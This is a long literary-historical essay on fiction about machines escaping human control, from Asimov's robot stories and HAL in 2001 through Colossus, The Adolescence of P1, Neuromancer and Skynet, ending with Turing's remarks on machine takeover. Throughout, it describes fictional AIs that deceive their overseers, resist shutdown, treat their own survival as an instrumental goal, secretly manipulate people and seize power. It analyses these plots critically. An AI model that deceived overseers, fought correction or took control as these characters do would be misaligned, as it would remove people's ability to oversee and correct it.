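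Asimov's Three Laws reached print gradually. According to an encyclopedia article, *Three Laws of Robotics*, "Robbie" and "Reason" did not mention them, "Liar!" mentioned only the First, and all three first appeared together in "Runaround". The article also traces the words about inaction to "The Latest Decalogue", Arthur Hugh Clough's Victorian satire on hypocrisy, which Asimov himself named as the source. In the poem, a modern commandment forbids killing but adds that one need not strive "officiously to keep alive".

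### A robot with a creed

"Reason" (1941) is about a robot that rejects its makers but still does its job perfectly. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth, have just assembled QT-1, or Cutie, to run it, but he does not believe they made him. He argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and that people are soft, need sleep and get their energy from food, so something greater must have made him. He decides that his creator is the station's energy converter, which everyone aboard serves, and calls it the Master.

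The engineers cannot argue Cutie out of this. When they assemble another robot in front of him, he replies that they only joined parts the Master had created. He has read the station's books and thinks the Master supplied them to comfort inferior minds. He converts the other robots and bars the two men from the control room. Then an electron storm arrives, and even a slight wobble in the beam would burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie holds the beam steadier than the engineers have ever seen anyone do it, though he does not believe in Earth and says he was only keeping the dials where the Master wanted them.

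Powell decides that Cutie's beliefs do not matter, and even suggests sending new robots to him to learn the creed before they take over other stations. In the 1950 book, Powell also uses the Laws to explain the mutiny. Cutie can run the beam more safely than people can, so the First Law requires him to keep them away from the controls, even if he does not know that this is why he does it. Since the magazine version did not mention the Laws, Asimov probably added the explanation later. It changes the story from a mild case of revolt to a case of reinterpretation. In both versions, Cutie's makers built him to accept only reason but gave him no grounds for trusting what they told him.

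Powell's conclusion is too optimistic. Cutie protects Earth because engineers chose the dial settings, and so far he has believed that the Master wants the same readings they do. If the receiving station caught fire and someone radioed him to switch off the beam, he would have no reason to listen, and his behavior in one storm doesn't show what he would do.

### How two rules trap a robot

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) is set on Mercury, where the cells that protect Powell and Donovan's station from the sun are failing. The men need selenium to repair them, and only the robot Speedy can fetch it. Donovan tells him to get some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still out there, running in circles around the pool, and when the men reach him he talks nonsense and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

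In a robot's brain, each Law sets up what Asimov calls a potential, which works rather like a force. Normally an order outweighs the danger to the robot, so a robot sent into danger will go. But Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so his manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law. Donovan also gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's pull. Carbon monoxide seeping out of the ground near the pool eats away iron, so the danger grows as Speedy gets closer.

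Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones can show how the trap works. Suppose the casual order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant force of 20, while the danger pushes him away with a force of 60 at the pool's edge, and this push drops by 5 for every 100 metres he moves away.

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 20 | 10 | moves closer |
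| 800 m | 20 | 20 | stays at this distance |
| 600 m | 20 | 30 | backs away |

Whenever Speedy moves closer to the pool than 800 metres, or farther away, the stronger force brings him back. Both forces act along the line between him and the pool, so neither stops him from moving sideways, and he runs in a circle around it.

With these numbers, neither decision alone would have kept him from going all the way in. An urgent order with a pull of 80 would have taken him there. So would the casual order if the manufacturer had left the Third Law at a quarter of its strength, because the push would never have risen above 15.

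The engineers first try to drive Speedy out by increasing the danger. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. If the extra gas adds 10 to the push everywhere, the balance moves from 800 metres to 1,000. Speedy retreats, but he goes back when the gas drifts away. Powell realises that changing either force only changes the size of the circle.

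Powell then walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive on his own, and calls for help. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy recovers and carries him to the shade. One of the older robots also sets out to rescue Powell, although he orders it to stop and its rules forbid it to walk without a rider. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in about 42 minutes.

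This is the clearest example of the conflicting-orders plot. Speedy runs in circles although he doesn't want to and nobody told him to. Clarke compares him to Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay, and suggests that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and choose a way out at random. A random choice would free Speedy, but he might still not fetch the selenium.

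### Where the Laws fail

Clarke treats the robot stories as tests of a design and sorts the failures by type. Many come from ambiguous words. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins an expensive experiment, because the robot is much stronger than a person. The term "human being" causes worse trouble. A robot's builder decides what it will recognise as human, so a robot that identifies people by their accent could injure a foreigner without breaking any Law.

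Other failures come from situations that the Laws do not cover. Read strictly, the First Law does not let a robot injure one terrorist to save a crowd, although several of Asimov's later robots reason that it does, by comparing the number of lives at stake. A robot that knew what to do might still misread the situation. In a 2026 article in Deseret News, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach asks how a robot would tell whether a person holding a knife over a fallen soldier is a combatant or a medic.

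Tampering with the Laws is also dangerous. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research base work for short periods in radiation that does them little harm, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them. So officials obtain some robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, but the shortened Law would not then require it to do so.

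Clarke adds a case he thinks Asimov missed. If someone orders a robot to do nothing until he says its name again, it might stand by while a person comes to harm. A burglar could use such an order to disable a robot guard.

Asimov welcomed these failures, writing that he was relieved there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep supplying him with plots. Rules that worked would have made dull stories, so it is odd that people have so often treated the Laws as a serious proposal, and that the European Parliament mentioned them in a 2017 resolution on robots. The stories mainly show how three sensible rules go wrong, but they are weak evidence about real rules because Asimov was looking for ways the Laws could fail.

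### The Machines that run the economy

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, contains Asimov's most far-reaching example of reinterpretation. In 2052 four great computers, the Machines, direct the world's economy. Engineers used each electronic brain to help design a more complicated one, about ten times over, and no human can now check the result. (The British statistician I. J. Good later used the term "intelligence explosion" for rapid growth in ability once machines design better machines.) There is no war or unemployment, but small errors have begun to appear, and Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to explain them.

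The errors are minor. World Steel has overproduced, a canal in Mexico is late, and an iodine plant has failed because the Machine let a competitor open nearby without warning the plant's manager. Byerley discovers that the people involved tend to belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the Society. He has someone ask a Machine about the steel, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

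In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Stephen Byerley suspects that executives are causing economic errors by disobeying the Machines that manage the world economy. Susan Calvin disagrees. The Machines treat disobedience as data and allow for it in their next answers, so she concludes that the errors must be deliberate. She reasons that machines working for everyone will read the First Law as protecting humanity rather than each person, and that economic disruption harms humanity most. Destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of disruption, so they have to protect themselves. They ease their opponents out of important positions as gently as possible, and they keep quiet because the truth would hurt people's pride.

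Self-protection is the lowest of the three Laws, so an individual robot must give it up whenever it conflicts with the other two. Calvin argues that the highest Law requires the Machines to protect themselves because humanity needs them. Their survival is thus an instrumental goal, which they adopt without malice or any wish to live. The same reasoning could justify much more than self-protection. Calvin says that if people would be happier in a farming society, or one ruled by castes, the Machines will lead them there, preferably without telling them. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

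Calvin admits she is guessing, but her theory would be hard to disprove because any mistake by a Machine could be part of a hidden plan. She takes the Machine's refusal to explain itself as further support. A broken computer run by incompetent officials would have produced much the same evidence. If she is right, the makers wrongly assumed that a rule about individual people would keep its meaning in a system that dealt only with populations, and they had given up the ability to check whether it did.

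Haynes argues that stories like this one undermine Asimov's optimism, perhaps without his noticing, because the robots are cleverer than the people and almost every failure turns out to be a human error. Byerley may be a robot. In "Evidence" (1946), a rival accuses him of being one, and Calvin says that nobody can tell a robot from a very good man by how they behave.

In a 1985 novel, Asimov made the Machines' reading of the First Law explicit. A robot in the novel formulates the Zeroth Law, which puts the safety of humanity above that of any one person. A human roboticist asks, "Can you point to humanity?" A robot can see whether it has injured someone, but it can only estimate what will injure humanity, and a mistaken estimate could justify almost anything. The robots adopt the law anyway because they consider themselves better judges than anyone else.

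### Perfect service

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding* in 1947, three years before "The Evitable Conflict". In it, similar reasoning leads to a much worse result. Its robots, the humanoids, are ordered to guard people from harm, so they take over cooking, driving, building and anything else that might hurt someone, until people have nothing left to do. lukeprog calls the story an example of "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying the words of a goal in a way its author did not intend. Bostrom's term came more than sixty years later, so it reflects how people now read Williamson, not what he meant.

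Whether the humanoids are obeying their orders literally or reinterpreting them, their inventor, Sledge, clearly erred in making those orders impossible for anyone to change, including himself. He did so because he had seen people turn an earlier discovery of his into a weapon. When he sees what the humanoids have done, he tries to destroy the central computer that controls them, and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up delighted with them.

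Campbell's machine of 1935 notices that it is making its users helpless, so it leaves. The humanoids cannot reach that conclusion, because independence is not among the things they are meant to protect. Asimov's Machines fall between the two, since they consider human pride, but only enough to hide what they are doing. Campbell wrote or edited all three stories, so their common theme may reflect his taste more than a widespread fear.

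Williamson later connected "With Folded Hands" with the atomic bomb and the feeling that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. Asimov drew a different lesson from the bomb, saying that after Hiroshima people could see that science fiction writers were not merely "dreamers and crackpots".

Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), another *Astounding* story, is funnier and closer to ordinary life. Nearly every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to a central store of information. A slight manufacturing fault lets one of them, Joe, combine facts in new ways. Joe makes this ability available through every other logic, so people who ask how to rob a bank or commit an undetectable murder get answers as efficiently as people who ask harmless questions.

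The narrator, a repairman, explains that Joe only wants to work properly, unlike the ambitious robots in stories who decide to wipe out the human race. By 1946, Leinster could evidently expect readers to know such robots well enough to enjoy the contrast.

Most of the plot follows from literal obedience, as people ask questions and get correct answers. But Joe decides on its own to extend the service to everybody. The makers had relied on their machines being too stupid to put the available facts together, and had no other safeguard. They cannot turn the system off, because banking, communications and government all run on it. The fault is in one machine that a man can carry, so the repairman solves the problem by finding Joe in a family's home, disconnecting it, and keeping it in his cellar.

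Stories about computers became common in the following years, and by the early 1960s the mathematician Marcia Ascher could make a survey of them.

### Weapons that breed

The First Law depends on robot builders wanting their machines not to hurt people. Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) begins with a government that wants its machines to kill. Near the end of a long war between East and West, the losing Western side builds small killing machines called "claws", which repair themselves and make more of their kind in underground factories. When the claws become too dangerous for their designers to approach, the designers leave them to operate on their own.

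The claws start to design their own successors. The new models look like people, such as a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, because soldiers on both sides will take such people into their bunkers. One character wonders whether the claws are the next species, "The race to come after man". In the last lines the hero, who is about to die, notices that one model carries a bomb made to be used against the other models.

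Dick brings back the evolution plot, but in his version, unlike Butler's and Wright's, designers choose the machines' aim, which is to kill enemy soldiers. Over generations of redesign, the claws get better at killing but lose the limit on whom they kill. The mistake was to give the machines control of the factories as well as the weapons, because after that nobody could correct the next model.

Anatoly Dneprov, a Soviet writer, used a similar idea in "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor puts one self-copying metal crab on a desert island, with piles of various metals as raw material. He expects the crabs to develop through competition into better and better weapons, without further work from him. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes echoes of "Second Variety", though both writers could have drawn on news of the arms race.

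The experiment succeeds. The crabs multiply, fight one another for metal, and grow larger and more effective. But the inventor has assumed that the competition will serve his own purpose, when it actually selects for crabs that are good at getting metal, whether or not they would be of any use to an army. Eventually a large crab detects the metal in his false teeth and kills him for it.

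## Computers that take command in novels and films, 1966 to 1984

Leinster's Joe was unusual in 1946, when most fictional machines with their own goals had bodies and did harm directly. From the mid-1960s, writers increasingly wrote instead about computers that never move but control missiles, a spaceship or a network of other computers. Real computers were already doing similar work. The US Air Force's SAGE system, which entered service in 1958, used enormous computers to track aircraft and guide interceptors toward them.

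A computer of this kind does not need to be strong, because it already runs something people depend on. That also makes it hard to switch off, since people would lose whatever it runs.

### Computers built for war

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the North American president hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to a computer sealed inside a mountain. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has made sure that nobody, including himself, can tamper with it. The idea is that a computer will not panic or lose its temper, and that no enemy will attack if retaliation is certain.

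Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers begin by exchanging simple mathematics and quickly go beyond anything people know. The governments get scared and cut the link, but restore it after each computer launches a missile. When Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus finds out and has people killed, and it ends up ruling the world.

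Each step Colossus takes follows fairly naturally from its job. People start wars, so a computer that must prevent war has a reason to take the decision away from them. It needs its missiles to do this, so it protects them. Control of the weapons is an instrumental goal, much as survival is for Asimov's Machines, but Colossus, unlike the Machines, has no rule that makes it consider harm to humans. In most of the plot, the computer is reinterpreting its instructions, though the president did ask for a defence no human could overrule. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer also promises to end famine and disease, which nobody had asked it to do.

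lukeprog lists the novel as a possibly very likely scenario, in which two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and one computer improves itself enough to take over. The race does explain why both sides hand over their weapons so early. But the takeover itself depends on the two computers cooperating, across the very border they were built to defend.

In the same year a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, made a similar argument as a forecast. A government that restricts the information its machine receives will get worse advice, but one that doesn't will surrender the country to the machine's judgment. Cade expected governments to build such machines anyway, because a country led by one would dominate the others. The argument doesn't depend on the machine having intentions, bad or otherwise.

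In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to manage a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers, which calls itself AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone except five people. When the story begins, it has been torturing them for 109 years.

AM's motive is hatred. Its makers accidentally gave it a mind but no way to use it except for war, and it cannot go anywhere or make anything of its own. The story follows the revolt plot of *R.U.R.*, but the machine is a prisoner rather than a worker. The account of AM's motive comes from one of its victims, whose mind AM may have damaged, and doesn't explain why a computer for planning battles would be able to hate. A machine whose only goals were security or resources would have no reason to keep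 five people alive to torment them. lukeprog cites the story beside Cade's argument about a single world authority. That argument fits the merger of the three computers but has little to do with AM's feelings.

### HAL's missing motive

The American director Stanley Kubrick wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) with the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out a few months after the film. In both, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship carrying two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three more in hibernation. Only HAL knows the mission's real purpose, which is to investigate signs of alien intelligence.

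In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reports that a unit in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts, Bowman and Poole, test it and find nothing wrong, and HAL blames human error. They go where HAL cannot hear them to discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips. He kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off the life support of the sleeping crew and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece while HAL pleads with him. No character explains why HAL made the false report.

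An early screenplay by Kubrick and Clarke, reposted online as *2001 a space odyssey script* (2024), includes an explanation that a man named Simonson sends to Bowman from Earth after HAL is shut down.

1. HAL's makers programmed him to tell the truth.
2. For security reasons, they also ordered him to lie to the crew about the purpose of the mission.
3. When the astronauts questioned him about it, he had to lie, and the conflict gradually gave him something like neurotic symptoms.
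4. The symptoms centred on the radio link with Earth, perhaps because he blamed the people there for his orders.
5. The threat of disconnection was the last straw. HAL had never been unconscious, so it must have seemed like death.

Simonson calls this "very speculative" but does not think anyone can blame HAL much, because "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience."

In the screenplay, HAL also has a legalistic streak that is missing from the film. After Poole's death, Bowman orders him to release the controls for waking the other astronauts. HAL quotes a rule that the computer must take over when the crew are dead or incapacitated, and decides that Bowman is too upset to count as fit. When Bowman threatens to disconnect him, HAL warns that the ship would become "a helpless derelict". He then apologises, promises to follow all orders, and opens the outer doors to let the air out. The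 trouble begins with conflicting orders, but HAL also reinterprets rules and deceives Bowman to get his way.

The archive record in *2001* describes another version, a screenplay by Kubrick and Clarke dated October 1965 to February 1966, in which a second HAL talks to Bowman in the computer's brain room and tells him what has gone wrong with the first. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces dialogue in which this second computer introduces itself as "HAL's friend" and advises Bowman to go ahead with the disconnection.

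Kubrick then cut nearly everything of this kind. In *What was HAL?*, a study based on Kubrick's papers, Abrams (2017) dates the largest cuts to between November 1967 and the summer of 1968, when Kubrick removed the narration, a prologue of interviews with scientists and much of the dialogue. Kubrick told *Playboy* in 1968 that he did not want to provide "a verbal road map" that viewers would feel obliged to follow. He chose to leave HAL's motive open in the film, although he and Clarke had worked one out in detail.

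### Competing explanations of HAL

Clarke's novel keeps the conflict between HAL's honesty and the secret he must keep from the crew. According to Mind Matters (2026), this conflict produces something close to guilt, and HAL kills Poole to cover up his lie about the antenna. The article contrasts him with Kubrick's colder HAL, who kills to protect secret orders. Clarke repeated his explanation in a sequel. In its film adaptation, *2010* (1984), HAL's creator says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and became paranoid. The web page *2001* credits this scene with making HAL sympathetic again.

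Kubrick gave a different account in a 1969 interview with the critic Joseph Gelmis, quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* He said HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" when faced with proof that he could make mistakes. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)* instead attributes the killings to a "bad story" that HAL tells himself, in which the crew are a danger to the mission.

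Once HAL knows that the astronauts may disconnect him, all these explanations predict much the same behavior. Whether he wants to live, finish the mission, hide a lie or avoid admitting a mistake, he has a reason to get rid of them. The explanations differ mainly over why he made the false report about the antenna that started the conflict. Wounded pride cannot explain the report, because HAL had no earlier mistake to be ashamed of. Loyalty to the mission does not explain it either, since a false alarm only draws suspicion.

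Conflicting orders do explain HAL's fault report, and one scene in the film fits this explanation well. HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and mentions rumours of something dug up on the moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is only assessing the crew's psychology. HAL agrees and almost immediately announces the fault in the antenna. The scene makes sense if HAL is getting as close to the secret as he can and breaking down when he has to stop. But a viewer who has never read Clarke could easily miss this.

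HAL and Asimov's robot Speedy both have incompatible instructions. Speedy only runs in circles, but HAL controls the ship, so he can end the conflict by killing the crew, which leaves him nobody to lie to. The mission planners could easily have avoided this conflict by telling the astronauts the truth or by putting the secret in a sealed envelope instead of giving it to HAL.

### What Kubrick asked the scientists

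Kubrick consulted two important figures in computing, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the British statistician I. J. Good. Each man's contribution is partly documented.

In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, filmed in 2011 for Web of Stories, Minsky recalls that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, which he hoped to use for much of the film. Kubrick toured several laboratories and decided that the graphics were not good enough, so artists drew all the images on HAL's screens by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him that their voices would probably be very good but that they would not understand very well what they were saying.

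HAL understands what he is saying, so on this question Kubrick went well beyond the advice he was given. Minsky also had little chance to influence HAL's motives, because Kubrick would not tell him the plot. Minsky says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that he knew only that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. His clearest contribution was to the ship's small pods, one of which HAL uses to kill Poole. Minsky (2011) says in *I created part of "2001"* that he sketched the pods' hands on the back of an envelope and that Kubrick built exactly those.

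David Stork, a computer scientist who knew Minsky, writes that Kubrick asked Minsky countless questions about what computers might be able to do in 33 years. This account relies on memories from more than forty years later and may be incomplete.

Good's part is harder to establish. He visited the studio at Borehamwood, near London, but accounts of his life include little about what he told Kubrick there. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* suggests that he must have seemed the obvious person to ask because of his 1965 paper on machines more intelligent than people, and Virginia Tech, his last university, says that HAL "presumably owed much" to him, but both are guesses. The date is also uncertain. The obituary *Professor Jack Good* describes the job as one of his first in America, where he moved in 1967, while Virginia Tech places it before the move. The earlier date fits better, because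 Kubrick filmed the actors in England between December 1965 and July 1966.

The novel contains firmer evidence of influence, because Clarke names Minsky and Good in it. He writes that in the 1980s they showed how to grow artificial brains automatically, by a process like the development of a human brain, and that nobody would ever know the details of any particular one. This influence concerns how HAL came to have a mind, but the conflict that drives him to murder has nothing to do with how his brain was grown.

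Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the scientists influenced Kubrick much more than this, and that he trusted and embraced their predictions. She quotes him saying that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine more intelligent than people, and able to learn from experience, would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. Kubrick thought he had got the idea from such theorists, but he names none. Minsky's answer about speech was also more cautious than the film, so it is not clear that either consultant told him this.

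HAL sings "Daisy Bell" as Bowman disconnects him, a detail that also came from a laboratory. In 1961 an IBM 704 computer sang the song in a synthesised voice. Clarke had heard the computer sing it at Bell Labs, although The Register's *2001* (2018) treats the shared song almost as a coincidence.

IBM helped with the equipment for *2001* and had reason to care how audiences would see its products. Abrams quotes a letter in which Kubrick asks his assistant Roger Caras whether the company knows that "one of the main themes of the story is a psychotic computer". Caras replied that he had told IBM's public relations director that HAL causes human deaths, and that the company did not object as long as nobody connected its name with the failure. IBM later had its logos taken off the ship's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. The letters show that IBM thought the film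 might change people's opinion of computers, but they don't show that it did.

### HAL as a yardstick

Computer scientists later compared real machines with HAL. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), a collection of essays by specialists, does this one aspect at a time, including his hardware, reliability, chess and speech. The book also includes an interview with Minsky titled "Scientist on the Set". According to the Computer History Museum, a related documentary also used HAL as a starting point for scientists to explain the state of their fields.

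According to a review in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Kubrick insisted on HAL's lip-reading scene for dramatic effect, although Clarke objected that no computer would ever be able to read lips. Stork, who edited the book, was a specialist in computerised lip-reading, but that does not mean he took up the subject because of HAL.

Heffernan calls HAL a "holy grail" for the AI industry and says that fiction inspires science, which inspires more fiction. The record of the 1960s and 1990s supports a weaker claim, that scientists gave Kubrick advice, some of which he used, and later scientists measured their progress against HAL. They were mostly interested in what HAL could do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett contributed an essay called "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" to Stork's book, but a reader can't infer from a chapter on chess whether its author expected computers to turn on their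 crews.

HAL's effect on other fiction is also easy to exaggerate. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes movie computers going from wanting to run a spaceship to wanting to run the world in the two years between HAL and the film of *Colossus*. But Jones had published the novel two years before *2001* came out, so at most *2001* made a studio keener to film it.

### Refusing, hiding and learning to survive

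The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete version in 1981. In it, the Pentagon builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan strategy. The fourteenth, GOLEM XIV, refuses to do so because it considers military supremacy trivial compared with questions about the nature of existence, and it advises general disarmament. It ends up at MIT, where it lectures to scientists on the limits of the human mind.

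Lem's GOLEM is neither angry nor ambitious. Its makers assumed that they could keep raising its intelligence without changing its purpose, but a mind that can examine everything else can also examine its purpose, and GOLEM decides that its own is not worth having. Bostrom has since argued the opposite, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Lem does not really answer this objection. GOLEM still wants to understand the universe, and Lem never makes clear why it keeps this curiosity after examining and rejecting its loyalty to the Pentagon.

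In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a Canadian student with no government project behind him writes a program to break into other people's computers unnoticed. It spreads from machine to machine, learns as it goes, and becomes intelligent some time after he thinks he has lost it. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had already described a program that copies itself across a network, though not one with a mind.

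lukeprog credits Ryan's novel with three ideas that AI researchers discussed much later. P1 finds new ways to improve its own intelligence. It adopts its own survival and a growing supply of computing power as instrumental goals. And it learns to fake its own death so that it can grow stronger in secret before acting against people, a move that Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

The first and third ideas are the most striking. The second is less surprising than it sounds, since a program written to spread and stay hidden already has orders to gather computers and avoid deletion. But P1 continues long after its author has any use for it, so those orders have become its own aims. The faked death also undermines the test that Bierce's Moxon applied to his vine, because an observer can infer a machine's goal from its behavior only if the machine is not trying to mislead the observer. HAL's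 promise to obey Bowman in the early screenplay is a smaller deception of the same kind.

James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) starts with a clear case of literal obedience. Someone on the moon asks a computer network to remove a ridge as quickly as possible. The network chooses the fastest method, bombarding the ridge with a launcher meant for sending ore into space, and nearly kills a survey team. The request did not include an instruction to avoid hurting anyone, because a human would not have needed one.

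The obvious remedy is a computer that can learn common sense, but Hogan's researchers worry that such a system might also learn to resist being switched off. To test this, they install a computer called Spartacus on a space station, give it a drive to survive, and have soldiers try to shut it down. It protects its power supply, then builds flying machines and fights back. The soldiers are close to losing when Spartacus realizes that the moving shapes it is fighting are also minds trying to survive, and stops fighting.

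The experiment has an obvious flaw. The researchers build in the survival drive, so they learn how hard it would be to defeat such a machine, but not whether a machine would develop the drive by itself. Spartacus's change of heart is also convenient. It starts to care about people as soon as it discovers that they have minds, but a machine could know this and not care, as HAL did when it tried to kill Bowman.

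### Wintermute and Skynet

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), people already expect AI to get out of control. The law limits how intelligent an AI may become, and a police force named after Alan Turing destroys any that tries to improve itself. An AI called Wintermute, owned by a rich family, wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer. It cannot remove its own restraints, so it recruits a hacker and several others through money, blackmail and impersonation.

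In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute is strongly driven to merge with another AI but cannot fully explain why. Marie-France Tessier-Ashpool, a dead member of the family that owns it, had the drive built in. Whether Wintermute set its own goal therefore depends on whom one counts as its maker, because she chose the goal and the living owners did not. The merged AI shows no interest in ruling people and would rather talk to another of its kind, which it has found in a different star system.

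In *The Terminator*, released the same year, a soldier from the future explains the war against the machines in a few sentences. The American military trusted a new defence computer with everything. It became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. He does not say why it saw them that way, but his account is enough for the plot, which only requires a reason for an unstoppable killer to arrive from the future.

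The familiar motive came seven years later, in *Terminator 2* (1991). *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) points to the scene in which a reprogrammed Terminator says that frightened people tried to shut the computer down, and that it fought back by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies in the United States. This makes survival the motive but does not explain why a defence computer would care about surviving.

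Jones, Clarke, Ryan and Gibson trace the machine's aim to something people did, whether an order, a secret, a program or a hidden instruction. Lem and Hogan partly do the same. Ellison gives AM a feeling and a grievance, Kubrick cut his explanation, and the first *Terminator* hardly offers one. Yet Rojas describes the most popular idea of machines gone wrong as the Skynet version, in which AI becomes conscious, decides that humans are the enemy and tries to wipe them out.

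Skynet's fame probably comes mainly from the size of the Terminator franchise. KQED counts six films, a television series, two web series and innumerable games, and far more people have seen at least one of these than have read *Golem XIV*. Skynet also has a recognizable face in its agent, Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Simplicity may have helped too, since a journalist can use Skynet in a headline without explaining it, whereas Clarke's account of HAL takes a paragraph. The film of *Colossus* explained its computer better and never became nearly as famous, but it also had no sequels and no Schwarzenegger, so the comparison cannot show how much Skynet's missing explanation mattered.

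In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from the real thing. The film affected US policy more directly than any of these other works, but Skynet, the computer system in *The Terminator* (1984), became more influential among general audiences.

Rojas thinks HAL is the better warning because HAL is caught between conflicting objectives and does not need to hate anyone. Rojas has to quote Simonson's message from the early screenplay to show what the conflict was, because Kubrick left the message out of the film.

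## What the founders of computing and AI took from fiction, 1947 to 1970

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had all written about machines escaping human control before *Colossus* and *2001* appeared, so any fiction that influenced those writings was older. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler, and Wiener also mentioned Čapek, several fairy tales and a horror story. Good mentioned science fiction in general and one story, without giving its title.

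These references prove that the three men knew some stories. Sometimes an argument would be incomplete without the story, but more often the writer has already made the point and tells the story so that readers will remember it.

### Turing's use of *Erewhon*

Turing, the British mathematician who described the general-purpose computer in theory in 1936, was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, according to his mother. She thought the novel had "possibly" set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) lists Butler's chapters on machines in its bibliography, and a year later he mentioned the novel in a BBC radio talk.

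Most of Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) explains how a machine could learn. Turing proposed that a schoolmaster who knows nothing about the machine's inner workings teach it English, chess and Go through a typewriter. The mechanic who built it may repair it or return it to an earlier state, but may not teach it, because he could choose lessons that steered it into a form he had planned in advance. Turing considered this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

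The machine keeps a list of everything it has said, heard and done, with indexes for finding similar situations. When it has to choose, it looks up what it did before and how that turned out, and at first takes the option with the most votes in its favour. Later it can study and improve this rule. It also needs some idea of a good outcome, so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine also comes to desire conditions that have regularly gone with pleasure, and an angry remark can eventually replace the pain key.

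A machine could acquire a goal of its own in this way, because the schoolmaster controls the keys but not everything else that happens when they are pressed. Turing presented the two keys as a way of teaching the machine and did not ask what other goals it might acquire. Marshall's machine of about 1867 also learned by association, though Turing almost certainly did not know of it.

Alan Turing discussed machines taking over only in the last paragraph of his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected intellectuals to oppose intelligent machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up, since the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage,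 "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon".

Turing's "therefore" is not fully justified. Long life, learning and conversation might make machines cleverer than people, but he does not explain why cleverer machines would want control or how they would get it. *Erewhon* provides part of the explanation. In Butler's treatise, machines can gain control without wanting it, because people keep improving them for profit and come to depend on them. If Turing meant "in the way" precisely, this is the only mechanism of takeover in his talk, though he did not describe it. He did not need Butler for the idea that machines might surpass people, since he had compared that prospect to being overtaken by another species of animal in a 1948 report that mentioned no novel.

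### Was Turing joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the last paragraph. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of his papers, wrote in 2004 that this vision of the future was by then hackneyed and no doubt "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has often written about Turing, called the paragraph gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, though she thought the humor had a serious side.

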